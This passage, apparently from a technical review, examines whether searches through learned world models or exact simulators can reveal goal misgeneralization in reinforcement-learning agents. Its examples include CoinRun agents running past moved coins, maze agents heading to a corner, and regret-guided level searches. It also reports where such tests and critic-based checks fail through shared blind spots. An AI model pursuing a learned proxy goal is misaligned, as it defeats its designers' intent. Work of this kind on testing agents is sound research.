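$$V^{\pi}-\hat V^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\epsilon(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $\epsilon(s_t,a_t)$ is the change in expected future return caused by the model's wrong prediction at step $t$. A model that predicts swimming levels very badly can still give the right return for an agent that never enters the water.

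A test of the CoinRun agent depends on the states it visits after the coin has moved, but the model's training loss doesn't measure errors in those states. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the loss averages over the states and actions in the recorded data, which depend on the policy that collected them. The survey also gives a version of the lemma with one term for the model's error on those data and another for the difference between the tested policy and the policy that collected the data. The second term is zero if the agent's own final policy collected the data. But the first term covers only scenes like the old ones, so a zero second term doesn't show that the model is accurate after the tester changes the starting scene.

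If a model's average error is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one recorded step in a thousand comes from a level with a coin on a ledge, the model could be completely wrong on all those steps and perfect on the rest. If the data contains no such steps, the training loss places no limit on the model's error on them.

Researchers can measure a world model's prediction error after a shift if they have real trajectories to compare with. The benchmark in *AnyGoal* (2026) trains world models only on a base dataset, then compares their errors on base trajectories with their errors on trajectories towards shifted goals. Each model's error is in its own units, such as pixels or internal codes, so the benchmark uses the relative change in error.

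Estimating a policy's regret requires a more accurate world model than predicting its behaviour does. Regret is the difference between the best policy's return and the tested policy's return, so the model has to get both right. Similarly, Rigter and colleagues bound the regret of a policy trained inside a world model using the sum of the model's average error along that policy's path and its average error along the truly best policy's path. In the ledge example, the wall-seeking agent's path resembles thousands of recorded runs, but the best policy climbs the ledge and touches a coin in mid-level, which never happens in the data. The model could therefore predict the agent's behaviour correctly and still underestimate its regret. A tester who already knows that any reachable coin is worth 10 doesn't need the model to estimate the best policy's return.

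Rigter and colleagues use their bound to decide where to collect data. They want a model that works for reward functions nobody has chosen yet, so they consider an exploration policy that seeks out the model's largest errors. They prove that if the model's average error under this policy is low in the worst version of the environment, regret is low for every reward function. Their method therefore collects more data from the versions where it estimates that the model's error is highest.

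Applied to CoinRun, this would mean training the world model on levels with coins in many positions. But a developer who has such levels can test the policy in them directly. Training a world model is only worthwhile if the developer can reuse it, for instance to test many later policies, or if collecting general data is much cheaper or safer than running each new policy in the real environment.

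### Models that keep only what matters for value

So far, an accurate model has meant one that predicts the next state correctly. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should learn less than that. What it needs for planning is the right answer to a one-step calculation, the Bellman update:

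$$\mathcal{T}_{\pi}[v](s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\big].$$

The update takes a function $v$ that scores states, and returns the expected reward for the next step under policy $\pi$ plus the discounted score of the next state $S'$. Grimm and colleagues choose a set of policies, $\Pi$, and a set of scoring functions, $\mathcal{V}$. Two models are value equivalent for that choice when they give the same update for every policy in $\Pi$ and every function in $\mathcal{V}$. The models may predict different next states as long as the scores of those states agree.

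This freedom allows a model to leave out the coin. Suppose every function in $\mathcal{V}$ depends only on the distance to the end wall, much as the CoinRun agent's critic gave high estimates near the end whether or not a coin was in view. A model that keeps a coin on the ledge and a model that deletes it on the first step then produce the same scores, because both put the character at the same distance from the wall. Their rewards differ only when the character touches the coin on the ledge. The definition counts that difference, but in practice researchers check value equivalence on recorded transitions, and no recording from the training levels contains such a touch.

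*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, describes the ability to ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task as an advantage, which it often is for an agent that has to plan. Grimm and colleagues learned models of three simple tasks from the data of a random policy, trained new policies in those models and ran them in the real tasks. The value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models were small. But the training data determine what counts as unrelated, and in the original CoinRun levels the coin's position gives no information beyond what the wall already gives.

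The set of value-equivalent models shrinks as the set of policies $\Pi$ and the set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ grow. Grimm and colleagues show that, with a finite number of states and actions and a known reward, the freedom left in choosing a model decreases as the product of the number of independent policies and the number of independent functions increases. Only the true model remains once the policies cover every action and there are as many independent functions as states. A tester who expects to move the coin could add a function that depends on the coin's position, which would force the model to keep track of it. The tester would need to suspect in advance that the coin matters and have transitions in which its position varies.

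Grimm and colleagues interpret MuZero as approximately value equivalent with respect to many policies and many functions. He, Moerland and colleagues found that MuZero's model becomes less accurate for policies unlike those that collected its data, which is consistent with this interpretation. Models that predict images, such as Dreamer's, must meet a stricter requirement, which makes them a better starting point for a search.

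### Whether a capable agent must have an accurate model

A more hopeful argument is that if an agent can succeed only by predicting what its actions will do, a tester can perhaps count on a capable agent having an accurate model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*.

Their agent receives a goal as part of its input. Goals can be sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its rules never change. Under these conditions, the policy alone determines an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

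$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof extracts the estimate by giving the agent choices. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a jump from a certain spot lands on a ledge. The tester gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. If it first presses left, it succeeds when at most $k$ of its next hundred jumps land, and if it first presses right, it succeeds when more than $k$ land. A competent agent presses the button that gives it the better chance. The tester raises $k$ until the agent switches from right to left. If it switches at about 70, the jump lands about 70% of the time.

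For a perfect agent that can handle 201 subgoals, the error is at most 0.05 for a transition with a probability of 0.5 and at most about 0.003 for one with a probability of 0.001. The second bound is about three times the probability, so an agent can satisfy the theorem without having learned that the rare event can happen.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified extraction method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, but the average error of the extracted model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose actions partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. Its proof also requires far fewer goals, but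 the agent must still accept goals as input.

The CoinRun agent, by contrast, takes in only a screen and returns a move, so a tester cannot offer it a choice of goals. Its success in training also reveals much less about the environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much somebody with no knowledge of the environment's transition probabilities learns from being told which policy is optimal for a single reward function. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, the answer is exactly $n\log m$ bits, because the policy only identifies one best action in each state. For 100 states and five actions, that is about 232 bits, while a full model of the same environment contains 49,500 transition probabilities.

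The theorem would not apply to the agent even if it accepted goals. Richens and colleagues require every state to be reachable from every other, and the character cannot get from a level with the coin at the wall to one with the coin on a ledge. Competence in the training levels therefore does not require the agent to have learned anything about ledge levels. Richens and colleagues also combine their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt to conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals in a familiar environment.

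A model inferred from an agent's behaviour may make that behaviour look right even where the agent isn't competent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if a policy falls short on a set of goals in the real environment, there is a false model in which the same policy performs well on them. For the CoinRun agent, one such model would be a world in which the coin always ends up beside the wall, and testing the agent there would reveal nothing wrong. The theorem is about models reconstructed from a policy, but a world model trained on the same one-sided experience could have the same flaw.

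Some related methods need less from the agent. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovers the environment's dynamics from a model-free agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of the return from each action in each state. The method worked in several environments even when the goals fell well short of what the theory requires. But it still needs an agent that accepts goals and has Q-values. The CoinRun agent doesn't accept goals, and it has no Q-values because its critic scores only states.

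These results support a more limited expectation about the CoinRun agent. It gets past pits and enemies in levels where the coin has moved, so any model it has learned is probably good at predicting jumps and landings. Its success doesn't depend on what happens when it touches a coin on a ledge, so the model may predict that poorly. Imagined rollouts from such a model could still reveal that the agent has the wrong goal, as long as they kept the coin in view while the agent ran past.

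### How many rollouts it takes to find the failure

A simple calculation shows how much the model's accuracy in distinguishing scenes matters. Suppose a tester draws scenes at random and 1% of them are distinguishing. When the model renders a distinguishing scene faithfully, the rollout produces a flagged failure 80% of the time. In the remaining 20%, the agent hits the coin by luck or the scorer misses the failure. If the model is faithful in a fraction $f$ of distinguishing scenes, each rollout exposes the wrong goal with probability

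$$q=0.01\times f\times 0.8.$$

The chance of at least one find in $N$ independent rollouts is $1-(1-q)^N$. To make this 95%, the tester needs

$$N\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

The table gives the results for three values of $f$. The second column is for a model that is faithful in all the other scenes, and the last column shows the results if the tester chooses only distinguishing scenes.

| Distinguishing scenes rendered faithfully | Average fidelity over all scenes | Rollouts for a 95% chance, random scenes | Rollouts for a 95% chance, distinguishing scenes only |
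|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | about 415 | 3 |
| 5% | 99.05% | about 7,500 | 74 |
| 0% | 99% | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Average fidelity barely changes from the top row to the bottom, but the search goes from easy to impossible, so a developer who knew only that a world model was 99% accurate could not tell whether searching it would work. Better scene selection cuts the number of rollouts by a factor of about 100 in the first two rows but does not help in the third.

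The calculation assumes that the rollouts are independent and equally likely to produce a find. That assumption is reasonable if the tester draws every scene afresh from a fixed pool. It fails if the search keeps editing one promising scene, because a model that loses the coin in one version will probably lose it in the next. A thousand such rollouts may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

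The tester also doesn't know $f$, which limits how much a clean search can reassure them. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the policy has the wrong goal. Suppose also that the model has a 30% chance of rendering no distinguishing scene faithfully ($f=0$) and a 70% chance of rendering 90% of them faithfully ($f=0.9$). If 415 random scenes produce no failure, and a sound policy never triggers a false alarm, the probability of a wrong goal falls from 50% to about 25% by Bayes' rule. Further rollouts can't lower it below 23%, because a model with $f=0$ would never reveal the failure. In an exact simulator, 415 clean rollouts would lower it to about 3%.

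A shared blind spot makes this worse. If the policy and the model learned from the same levels, the gap in the data that gave the policy a wrong goal may also keep the model from producing rollouts that reveal it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that $f=0$ when the policy has a wrong goal. Then even an unlimited number of clean rollouts lowers the probability of a wrong goal from 50% to just 47%. A separate model trained on wider data helps to the extent that it is less likely to share the policy's blind spot.

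The tester can check for this problem by running the same search on a policy known to have the wrong goal, such as one trained to reach the wall. If 415 random scenes don't expose that policy, the model probably renders few or no distinguishing scenes faithfully, and a clean result for the policy under test means little. The check only covers proxies the tester has thought of, because someone has to train a policy to pursue each one.

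## Experiments with exact simulators

An exact simulator renders every distinguishing scene faithfully, so the fraction $f$ in the calculation above is 1. Researchers have done most experiments on goal misgeneralization in such simulators, by changing the code that builds the levels and running the agent in them. When a search there misses a wrong goal, the cause is the choice of levels or the scoring. The same search in a learned world model would have those problems plus the model's own errors, so these experiments show roughly the best results it could achieve.

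### Changes that expose a wrong goal

Besides CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues used three maze tasks, and in each, one change to the levels revealed goal misgeneralization. In the simplest task, a mouse looked for cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

The agent that usually chose a yellow gem over a red line had been trained to reach a yellow line. The line appeared at a random spot in each maze, so no position could serve as a proxy. In the test, the agent had to choose by either colour or shape. Its choice of the gem shows the wrong goal if the designers wanted it to collect lines, but the right one if they wanted it to collect yellow things. The training reward fits both goals, so even with a perfect simulator, somebody has to decide which behaviour is correct.

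In the task with keys and chests, the agent that collected more keys than it could use still opened most of the chests. Collecting the extra keys took time, which reduced its discounted return only slightly. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those pictures while chests remained unopened. A person could see this goal by watching the video, but not from the poor return alone.

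Testers can sometimes expose goal misgeneralization just by running rollouts longer than the training episodes. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world where it earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but earned no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

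The agent's own success created the situation that distinguished the intended goal from the one it had learned, so nobody had to edit a level to produce this failure. To find the failure in a learned model, a tester would need rollouts several times longer than the training episodes. The model would also have to stay accurate in a world without monsters, which its data might barely cover.

### How much variety prevents the problem

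Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of their training levels. Agents trained with a random coin in just 2% of levels were much less likely to run past the coin in the test levels, and larger shares reduced this behavior further.

Shah and colleagues replicated the CoinRun result using a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. They varied the range of coin positions in steps of 10% of the level's length. Agents that had seen coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level, a range of just three positions, went on to collect coins anywhere. The agents therefore did not need to see anything close to the full variety of levels.

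Agents needed more variety in training in the maze with the cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region. As the region grew, agents did better in fully random mazes, but they still relied on the cheese's usual location until the region was quite large. So no general figure exists for how much variety is enough, and Shah and colleagues point out that developers also have to foresee which kind of variety will matter.

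The two CoinRun studies disagree on a smaller point, whether the agents were drawn to the coin at all. Langosco and colleagues found signs that theirs were, weakly. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with the coin always at the end, and it earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible, which suggests that it hit coins only by accident. The groups used different algorithms and placed their coins differently, so each result could be right for its own agents. Making the coin invisible is an easy test in an exact simulator, which keeps track of the coin without drawing it. A video model can't run this test because it has no record of the coin apart from the picture.

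If a few per cent of CoinRun's training levels place the coin away from the wall, the agent mostly learns the right goal, and a search of its own model would find little. If none do, the agent learns the wrong goal, but its model has no training data on coins away from the wall. A search is most promising between these cases, where such levels are common enough for the model to learn from but too rare to correct the policy. Langosco and colleagues did not test shares between 0 and 2%, so their CoinRun results don't show whether this range exists.

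### Searching for levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a wide range of this kind in three grid worlds they designed. In each, a mouse moves around a 13-by-13 maze.

- In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse earns reward for reaching the cheese, which usually lies in the top left corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish. The episode ends when the mouse reaches either of them, but only the cheese earns reward.
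- In Keys and Chests, most levels have three keys and ten chests. Distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested every agent on distinguishing levels. They also found that agents with low returns on those levels still did well on ordinary ones and headed competently for the corner or the dish, so these agents had kept their skills but learned the wrong goal.

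The standard training method was domain randomization, which draws each training level at random from a fixed mix. The researchers compared it with two methods that look for levels where the policy has high regret. Robust prioritized level replay, the simpler method, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It draws new levels from the training mix, estimates the policy's regret on them and keeps those with the highest regret for the policy to practise on. ACCEL also makes 12 small random changes, such as moving a wall, to the levels the policy has just practised on, and stores the results if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these changes never moved the cheese away from the corner or the dish, or altered the number of keys and chests. ACCEL could therefore produce more distinguishing levels only after drawing one from the training mix.

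Both methods need an estimate of regret. The researchers tried an exact version, which calculates the best possible return for each maze, and a practical version, which uses the highest return the agent has achieved on it.

| Environment | Domain randomization | Regret-guided methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Wrong goal until about 10% of levels are distinguishing | All versions learn the right goal at 1%, and some at lower shares |
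| Cheese on a Dish | Right goal from about 1% | Most versions do better than domain randomization at lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | Wrong goal until about 10% | ACCEL with exact regret does well at every share above zero, but ACCEL with estimated regret does worse than domain randomization |

ACCEL with exact regret was the most reliable combination, doing well in all three environments at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to 0.001%. Level replay with estimated regret was the least reliable of the regret-guided versions overall. At a share of zero, neither method had a distinguishing level to select or copy.

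By rough arithmetic from the training settings, a run of Cheese in the Corner with domain randomization covers about 1.5 million levels. At a share of 1%, the policy trained on about 15,000 mazes with the cheese away from the corner and still learned to go to the corner. A world model trained on the same experience would have had 15,000 examples of the situation the policy got wrong, though it might not have learned from them. At a share of 0.001%, ACCEL drew only about 16 distinguishing levels, but using exact regret, it found them and copied them often enough to correct the policy.

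In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization gradually overcame the problem at a share of 0.1% when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-guided versions did after 200 million.

These are all training methods, whereas a tester would hold the policy fixed and search for bad levels. The most relevant measurement for testing is therefore the share of distinguishing levels among those the search selected. In every case except estimated regret in Keys and Chests, this share was higher than in the training mix, so selecting for high regret favored distinguishing levels without anyone specifying the proxy.

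A further experiment suggests that the search does not depend on how strongly the agent is biased towards the proxy goal. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers gave the agent six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, which biased it towards the dish. With one copy of each, all the methods, including domain randomization, were fairly robust. Adding copies of the dish's position made domain randomization much more likely to produce an agent with the wrong goal, but the regret-guided methods kept selecting distinguishing levels at about the same rate.

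### Edits that can create the missing level

A developer in the original CoinRun situation has no distinguishing levels to copy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a version of ACCEL whose final edit could change the relevant feature. In the two cheese tasks, that edit moved the cheese to a random square. In Keys and Chests, it made either keys or chests scarce, with equal probability. This version filled its store with distinguishing levels even when the training mix contained none, and it prevented goal misgeneralization with either measure of regret.

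This is the most encouraging result for a search through imagined rollouts because it shows that a search can reveal a wrong goal that the training levels could not. However, the researchers already knew that the cheese's position mattered and wrote a rule to change it.

In two intermediate versions, edits tended to pull levels back towards the ordinary kind. In one, the final edit placed the cheese again at random according to the training mix, so when distinguishing levels made up 1% of that mix, it returned 99 out of 100 edited levels to the ordinary kind. This version could create a distinguishing level by chance, but the next edit usually undid it, and the version that only copied levels did better. The other applied such edits less consistently, and its results fell in between. A learned world model might have a similar effect. If it tends to redraw unusual scenes to look like its training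 data, a search would keep losing the revealing scenes it found, even with well-chosen edits.

### When the search follows the wrong score

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than no search. The estimate treats the agent's highest return so far on a level as the best achievable. An agent wandering a maze with ten chests will sometimes open several quickly by luck, but this rarely happens when there are only three. The agent's highest return on a three-chest level therefore stays low, and its ordinary performance looks close to the best possible.

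In an invented example, the best possible return is 2.8 on each of two levels. On the distinguishing level, the policy averages 1.5 and its highest return so far is 1.7, so its estimated regret is 0.2 although its true regret is 1.3. On the ordinary level, it averages 2.3 and its highest return is 2.7, so its estimated regret is 0.4 and its true regret is 0.5. A search that selects levels by estimated regret keeps the ordinary level and discards the one that would have exposed the problem. ACCEL then makes edited copies of the ordinary level, which may be why it did even worse than simple level replay.

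Exact regret avoids this trouble, but calculating it takes a lot of computation even in a small maze. For Keys and Chests, the researchers' program compares 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests for every level. No comparable program exists for a robot tidying a kitchen. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate policy to estimate the best return, or using a value network's predictions. The second option needs care, since the CoinRun agent's critic had learned a proxy.

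Searching for the lowest return instead of for regret worked even worse. In Cheese in the Corner, about 18% of ordinary training levels are unsolvable because the cheese is completely walled off. When the search targeted low returns, unsolvable levels made up around 80% of the levels it stored for most training mixes. The agents learned so little from these levels that they failed even on ordinary ones.

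A policy can also pass nearly every test and still have gaps. The researchers ran one trained agent from each setting in 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese. Agents trained with better methods or a higher share of distinguishing levels handled more positions, but some still failed when the cheese was in particular squares. A few such squares would barely change an average over random positions. A tester can try every position in a maze this small, but can't try every combination in scenes that vary in dozens of ways.

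### Predicting a policy's choices without running it

Every rollout takes compute, so it would help to know in advance where a policy is likely to go wrong. Brown and Young tried to predict which of two objects their maze agents would choose, using only a description of each agent's training. Of the 298 agents, some had a single training stage, some had a second stage with a different target, and others had trained alongside a distracting object.

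Their method, which they call latent policy gradients, replaces each agent's network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, $w$, one for each colour or shape. An object with features $\phi$ has the value $v=\phi\cdot Sw$, where the matrix $S$ describes how readily agents pick up on each feature and how far they confuse one with another. If only that object is present, the predicted chance that the agent reaches it is $e^{v}/(1+e^{v})$. Training on a target $\phi^{(g)}$ then changes the numbers from $w_0$ to approximately

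$$w=w_0+\frac{\tau^{-1}-\phi^{(g)}\cdot Sw_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi^{(g)}\rVert^{2}}\,S^{T}\phi^{(g)}.$$

The fraction measures how far the target's value falls below a fixed level, $\tau^{-1}$, and training divides this shortfall among the target's features.

Suppose agents learn all features equally easily, all values start at zero and the fixed level is 4. An agent that trains on a red cross ends up with a value of 2 for "red" and 2 for "cross". It then trains on a black cross, which already has a value of 2 because of its shape. This leaves a shortfall of 2, so "cross" rises to 3 and "black" to only 1. "Red" stays at 2, so the agent would still choose a red ring over a black one, although black was the more recent target colour.

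The real agents showed all of these effects. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, a repeated feature became more valuable, and an already valuable feature made a new one harder to learn. An agent's most recent task may therefore be a poor guide to what it will pursue, so it is worth testing scenes that include objects from earlier stages.

The method predicted the agents' choices better than the simpler alternatives Brown and Young compared it with. After they fitted it to agents with one training stage, it could predict the preferences of agents with two. It also generalized from agents trained without distracting objects to agents trained with them. A developer with a good model of this kind could rank thousands of pairs of objects before running any rollouts and start with those where the policy seems likely to choose wrongly.

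But the method requires running other agents first. It has 57 parameters, which the researchers fitted to rollouts from agents of the same design in the same mazes. It also needs a list of the features that might matter. The researchers' list contained only colours and shapes, so the method could not have predicted a preference for the right-hand side of the maze. Reversing the two training stages could change an agent's preferences considerably, but the method captured little of this effect, and a version that ignored the order did almost as well. The researchers trained each agent only once, so they could not measure how much two agents with identical training would differ.

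It is also unclear which features agents will generally favour. Brown and Young's agents usually favoured shape over colour, while Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred the right colour to the right shape. The experiments used different objects, mazes and training, any of which could explain the reversal. A tester would be unwise to assume without checking that a preference for shape or colour in one environment will hold in another.

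### Reading the policy, or training on unlabelled levels

SYMPOL trains a decision tree as the policy, so a person can read the conditions under which it takes each action. If the tree never uses the position of the goal, the policy can't be steering towards it, and the tester knows which level to build to confirm the problem. A single test then replaces the search, but this only works when the tree is small enough to read. A policy that acts on raw pixels, like the CoinRun agent's, would be much harder to express as a readable tree.

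ACE, a method from the company Aligned AI, uses levels in which the coin has moved but gives the agent no reward information about them. The company reports that ACE overcame goal misgeneralization in CoinRun. This self-reported result is less well supported than the CoinRun failure itself, which two separate groups have reproduced. ACE requires the changed levels before deployment, so a developer without them would have to generate them, perhaps with a world model.

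## Experiments with models learned from an agent's own experience

The CoinRun agent already had one learned predictor that a tester could have consulted, its critic, which estimates the return the policy will go on to earn. If the coin is on a ledge, the policy will usually miss it, so an accurate critic would forecast a low return, and the tester would know about the problem without watching a rollout.

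### The agent's own forecast as a judge

The critic that Langosco and colleagues examined could not have served this purpose, because its estimates were high near the end of a level with or without a coin in view. The researchers calculated how much a small change in each pixel would alter the estimates, and found that the end wall influenced them at least as much as the coin did. If the coin has moved, the critic therefore predicts a higher return as the agent approaches the wall, when it should predict a lower one. This error occurs in the same levels where the policy goes wrong.

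The test with the permeable wall showed that the critic and the policy had still learned different proxies. A tester could look for this kind of disagreement. If a policy keeps leaving the states its own critic rates most highly, at least one of the two has learned the wrong thing.

However, this check misses the error when the policy and the critic are wrong in the same way. In a level with a solid wall and a coin on a ledge, the critic's estimate keeps rising as the agent runs to the wall. Langosco and colleagues also point out that a policy could learn the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value of every state. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that the goal is right, and when they disagree, the tester can't tell from that alone which one is wrong. The tester needs a measure of success that doesn't come from the agent, such as a rule that checks whether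 the character touched the coin.

This matters more for a Dreamer agent, because its critic helps train the policy on imagined rollouts. If the tester uses the same critic to judge the finished policy, pursuing any proxy goal the policy learned from it will count as success.

### Models that learn the wrong cause

A world model can fit its training data well and still be wrong about what causes what. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) demonstrated this in a small grid world. The agent loses health at every step and has to eat to stay alive. It collects keys, which open chests, and earns reward for each chest. On one map, the agent must pick up a key before it can get to the food. On another, the food is near the key and the chest is far away. On both maps, the agent usually has a key when it eats.

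The researchers fitted a causal model to recordings of play. A hand-written function turned each observation into features, such as the number of keys the agent held. A linear regression then predicted each feature from the features one step earlier, with a penalty that removed weak links. The regression almost always linked the gain in health to eating while holding a key, rather than simply to eating, whether the recordings came from a random policy or from one trained on the game's reward.

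The model learned the wrong link because of noise. The game sometimes shows food where there is none, which makes the true cause an unreliable signal. Volodin and colleagues give a simplified example in which the true signal is missing with probability $p$ and the false signal fails in a fraction $q$ of cases, which here would be the meals the agent eats without a key. A model that relies on the true signal has an average error of $p$, and one that relies on the false signal has an average error of $q$, so the regression does better with the false signal whenever $q<p$. If $p$ is 5%, the model would still get the cause wrong even if the agent ate 4% of its meals without a key.

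This makes searching the agent's own CoinRun model look harder. Such a search is most promising when levels with a moved coin are common enough for the model to learn from but too rare to correct the policy. A small coin that the encoder sometimes misses is a noisy signal, while the end wall is large and easy to represent. The model might therefore need more of these levels than the policy does, and then no frequency of moved-coin levels would meet both conditions.

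Volodin and colleagues corrected their model by training the agent to produce data that contradicted it. One method rewards the agent for reaching situations where the model's predictions are wrong. Another picks one link, such as the one from keys to health, and rewards the agent for making the first feature high while keeping the second low. A third rewards the agent for setting one feature to a chosen value while otherwise behaving much as before. To break the link between keys and health, the agent has to use its key on a chest and then eat. Once the data include those meals, the regression fits better when it relies on the food.

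The researchers aim for the model that holds up best against the least favourable policy:

$$G^{*}=\arg\min_{G}\max_{\pi}L_{\pi}(G),$$

where $L_{\pi}(G)$ is the error of model $G$ on data from policy $\pi$. This applies the same worst-case reasoning to a world model that minimax regret applies to a policy. In practice, they could only use the policies they had trained so far. Rewarding the agent for prediction errors worked best on the map where the key comes before the food, partly because nobody had to choose the right link to test. On the larger map, the regression never recovered the correct model without interventions.

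The model mispredicted the effect of eating because the agent's habits had left a gap in the data. The study measured whether the model's links were correct, not what the agent was pursuing, so it doesn't show that the policy shared the mistake. Correcting the model also required the real environment. The faulty model predicts that an agent that eats without a key gains no health, so more imagined rollouts would only have repeated the error.

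### Pong and the opponent's paddle

In the Atari game Pong, the program moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so the two are nearly always at the same height. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments showing that agents learn to use this misleading correlation to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. The agents' scores drop when researchers hide the opponent, or stop it moving while the ball travels towards the agent, though people have no trouble with either change. In the unmodified game, a map of the pixels that influenced the agent's decision could even convince an observer that the agent understood where to return the ball.

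Dillies and colleagues propose COMET, a method for extracting a causal world model that would help agents avoid such shortcuts. COMET first detects the objects on the screen. It then searches for short formulas that link each object's position to values in the game's memory, and for formulas that describe how those values change. Finally, a language model labels each value with its likely meaning, such as the ball's vertical speed.

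From about 8,000 steps of a game played by a person, COMET correctly identified both components of the ball's speed. Although the method was intended to separate the ball from the paddle, it also used the ball's vertical speed as the speed of the opponent's paddle. The real rule compares their positions and moves the paddle towards the ball. This is more complicated than "same speed as the ball", and the search favours simple formulas.

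This is the clearest example here of how a shared blind spot could arise. If a tester stopped the opponent's paddle inside this model to see whether a Pong agent could still return the ball, the model would set the paddle moving with the ball again on the next step. An agent that wrongly relies on the paddle's movement would then still return the ball and pass the test. Hiding the paddle from the agent's view would still expose this mistake, because the model predicts the ball's own motion correctly.

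COMET learned its model from a person's play rather than the agent's. This did not help, because the opponent follows the ball whoever is playing. Data from a different player can fill gaps caused by an agent's habits, but not gaps caused by the game's rules. COMET also reads the game's memory, which a model trained on images can't do.

Dillies and colleagues suggest solving the problem by changing the ball's speed in memory and checking whether this directly changes the paddle's movement. They edited memory by hand to check their results but had not yet built this step into COMET. They present models for only two games and do not report training an agent with either, so they have not shown whether the models lead to better decisions.

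### Unfamiliar behaviour in a familiar game

A learned model can also fail in an unchanged game when the agent acts unusually. He et al. measured this for MuZero by training 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout. They compared the total reward the model predicted for a given sequence of actions with the total in the real game.

The model's predictions for an agent's own behaviour were very accurate over short horizons. They became less accurate as the horizon grew, even though the longest horizon, ten steps (five in Breakout), was no further than the model had looked ahead in training. The researchers then checked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be.

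They also saved each agent at several stages of training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. This is encouraging for testing a finished policy in the model trained alongside it, but estimating regret also requires the return of a better policy, for which that model may be less accurate. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when used to evaluate later policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

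The study took all its starting states from ordinary play, so it didn't test how accurate MuZero's model is in scenes the agent has never encountered. A search through changed scenes would need the model to be accurate there, such as when a CoinRun agent runs past a moved coin, performing a familiar sequence of actions in an unfamiliar scene. The study also didn't separate errors in predicted reward caused by the encoder, the transitions and the reward predictor.

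### How a search can exploit a model's errors

MuZero chooses its moves by searching through the consequences its model predicts. A learned policy normally guides this search towards moves the agent would probably make. To find out how much the model contributes by itself, He and colleagues removed this guidance. They also replaced the learned estimates of later return with random rollouts inside the model. In Cart Pole, the unguided search did much worse with the learned model than with the real game's rules. It failed completely with the learned model in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

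In Cart Pole, the researchers confirmed that the free search visited action sequences where the model made larger errors. The usual guidance therefore saves time and also keeps the search where the model is more accurate.

In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) suspect a similar problem in TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model. When they trained it only on recordings, it succeeded in 12% of attempts at Push-T, which requires pushing a block into position, and in 4% of attempts at a task with a cube. The other four methods they compared scored between 62% and 94%. They conjecture that TD-MPC2's planner chose actions unlike those in the recordings, and that the model predicted good results for them.

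Ha and Schmidhuber showed in 2018 that a policy trained inside a learned model, or "dream", could transfer to the real environment, as Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. The policy's reward was a simple function of time, so the experiment did not depend on a learned reward predictor being right.

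A search over scenes can run into the same trouble as a search over actions. Write the apparent failure in scene $x$ as

$$\hat{s}(x)=s(x)+e(x),$$

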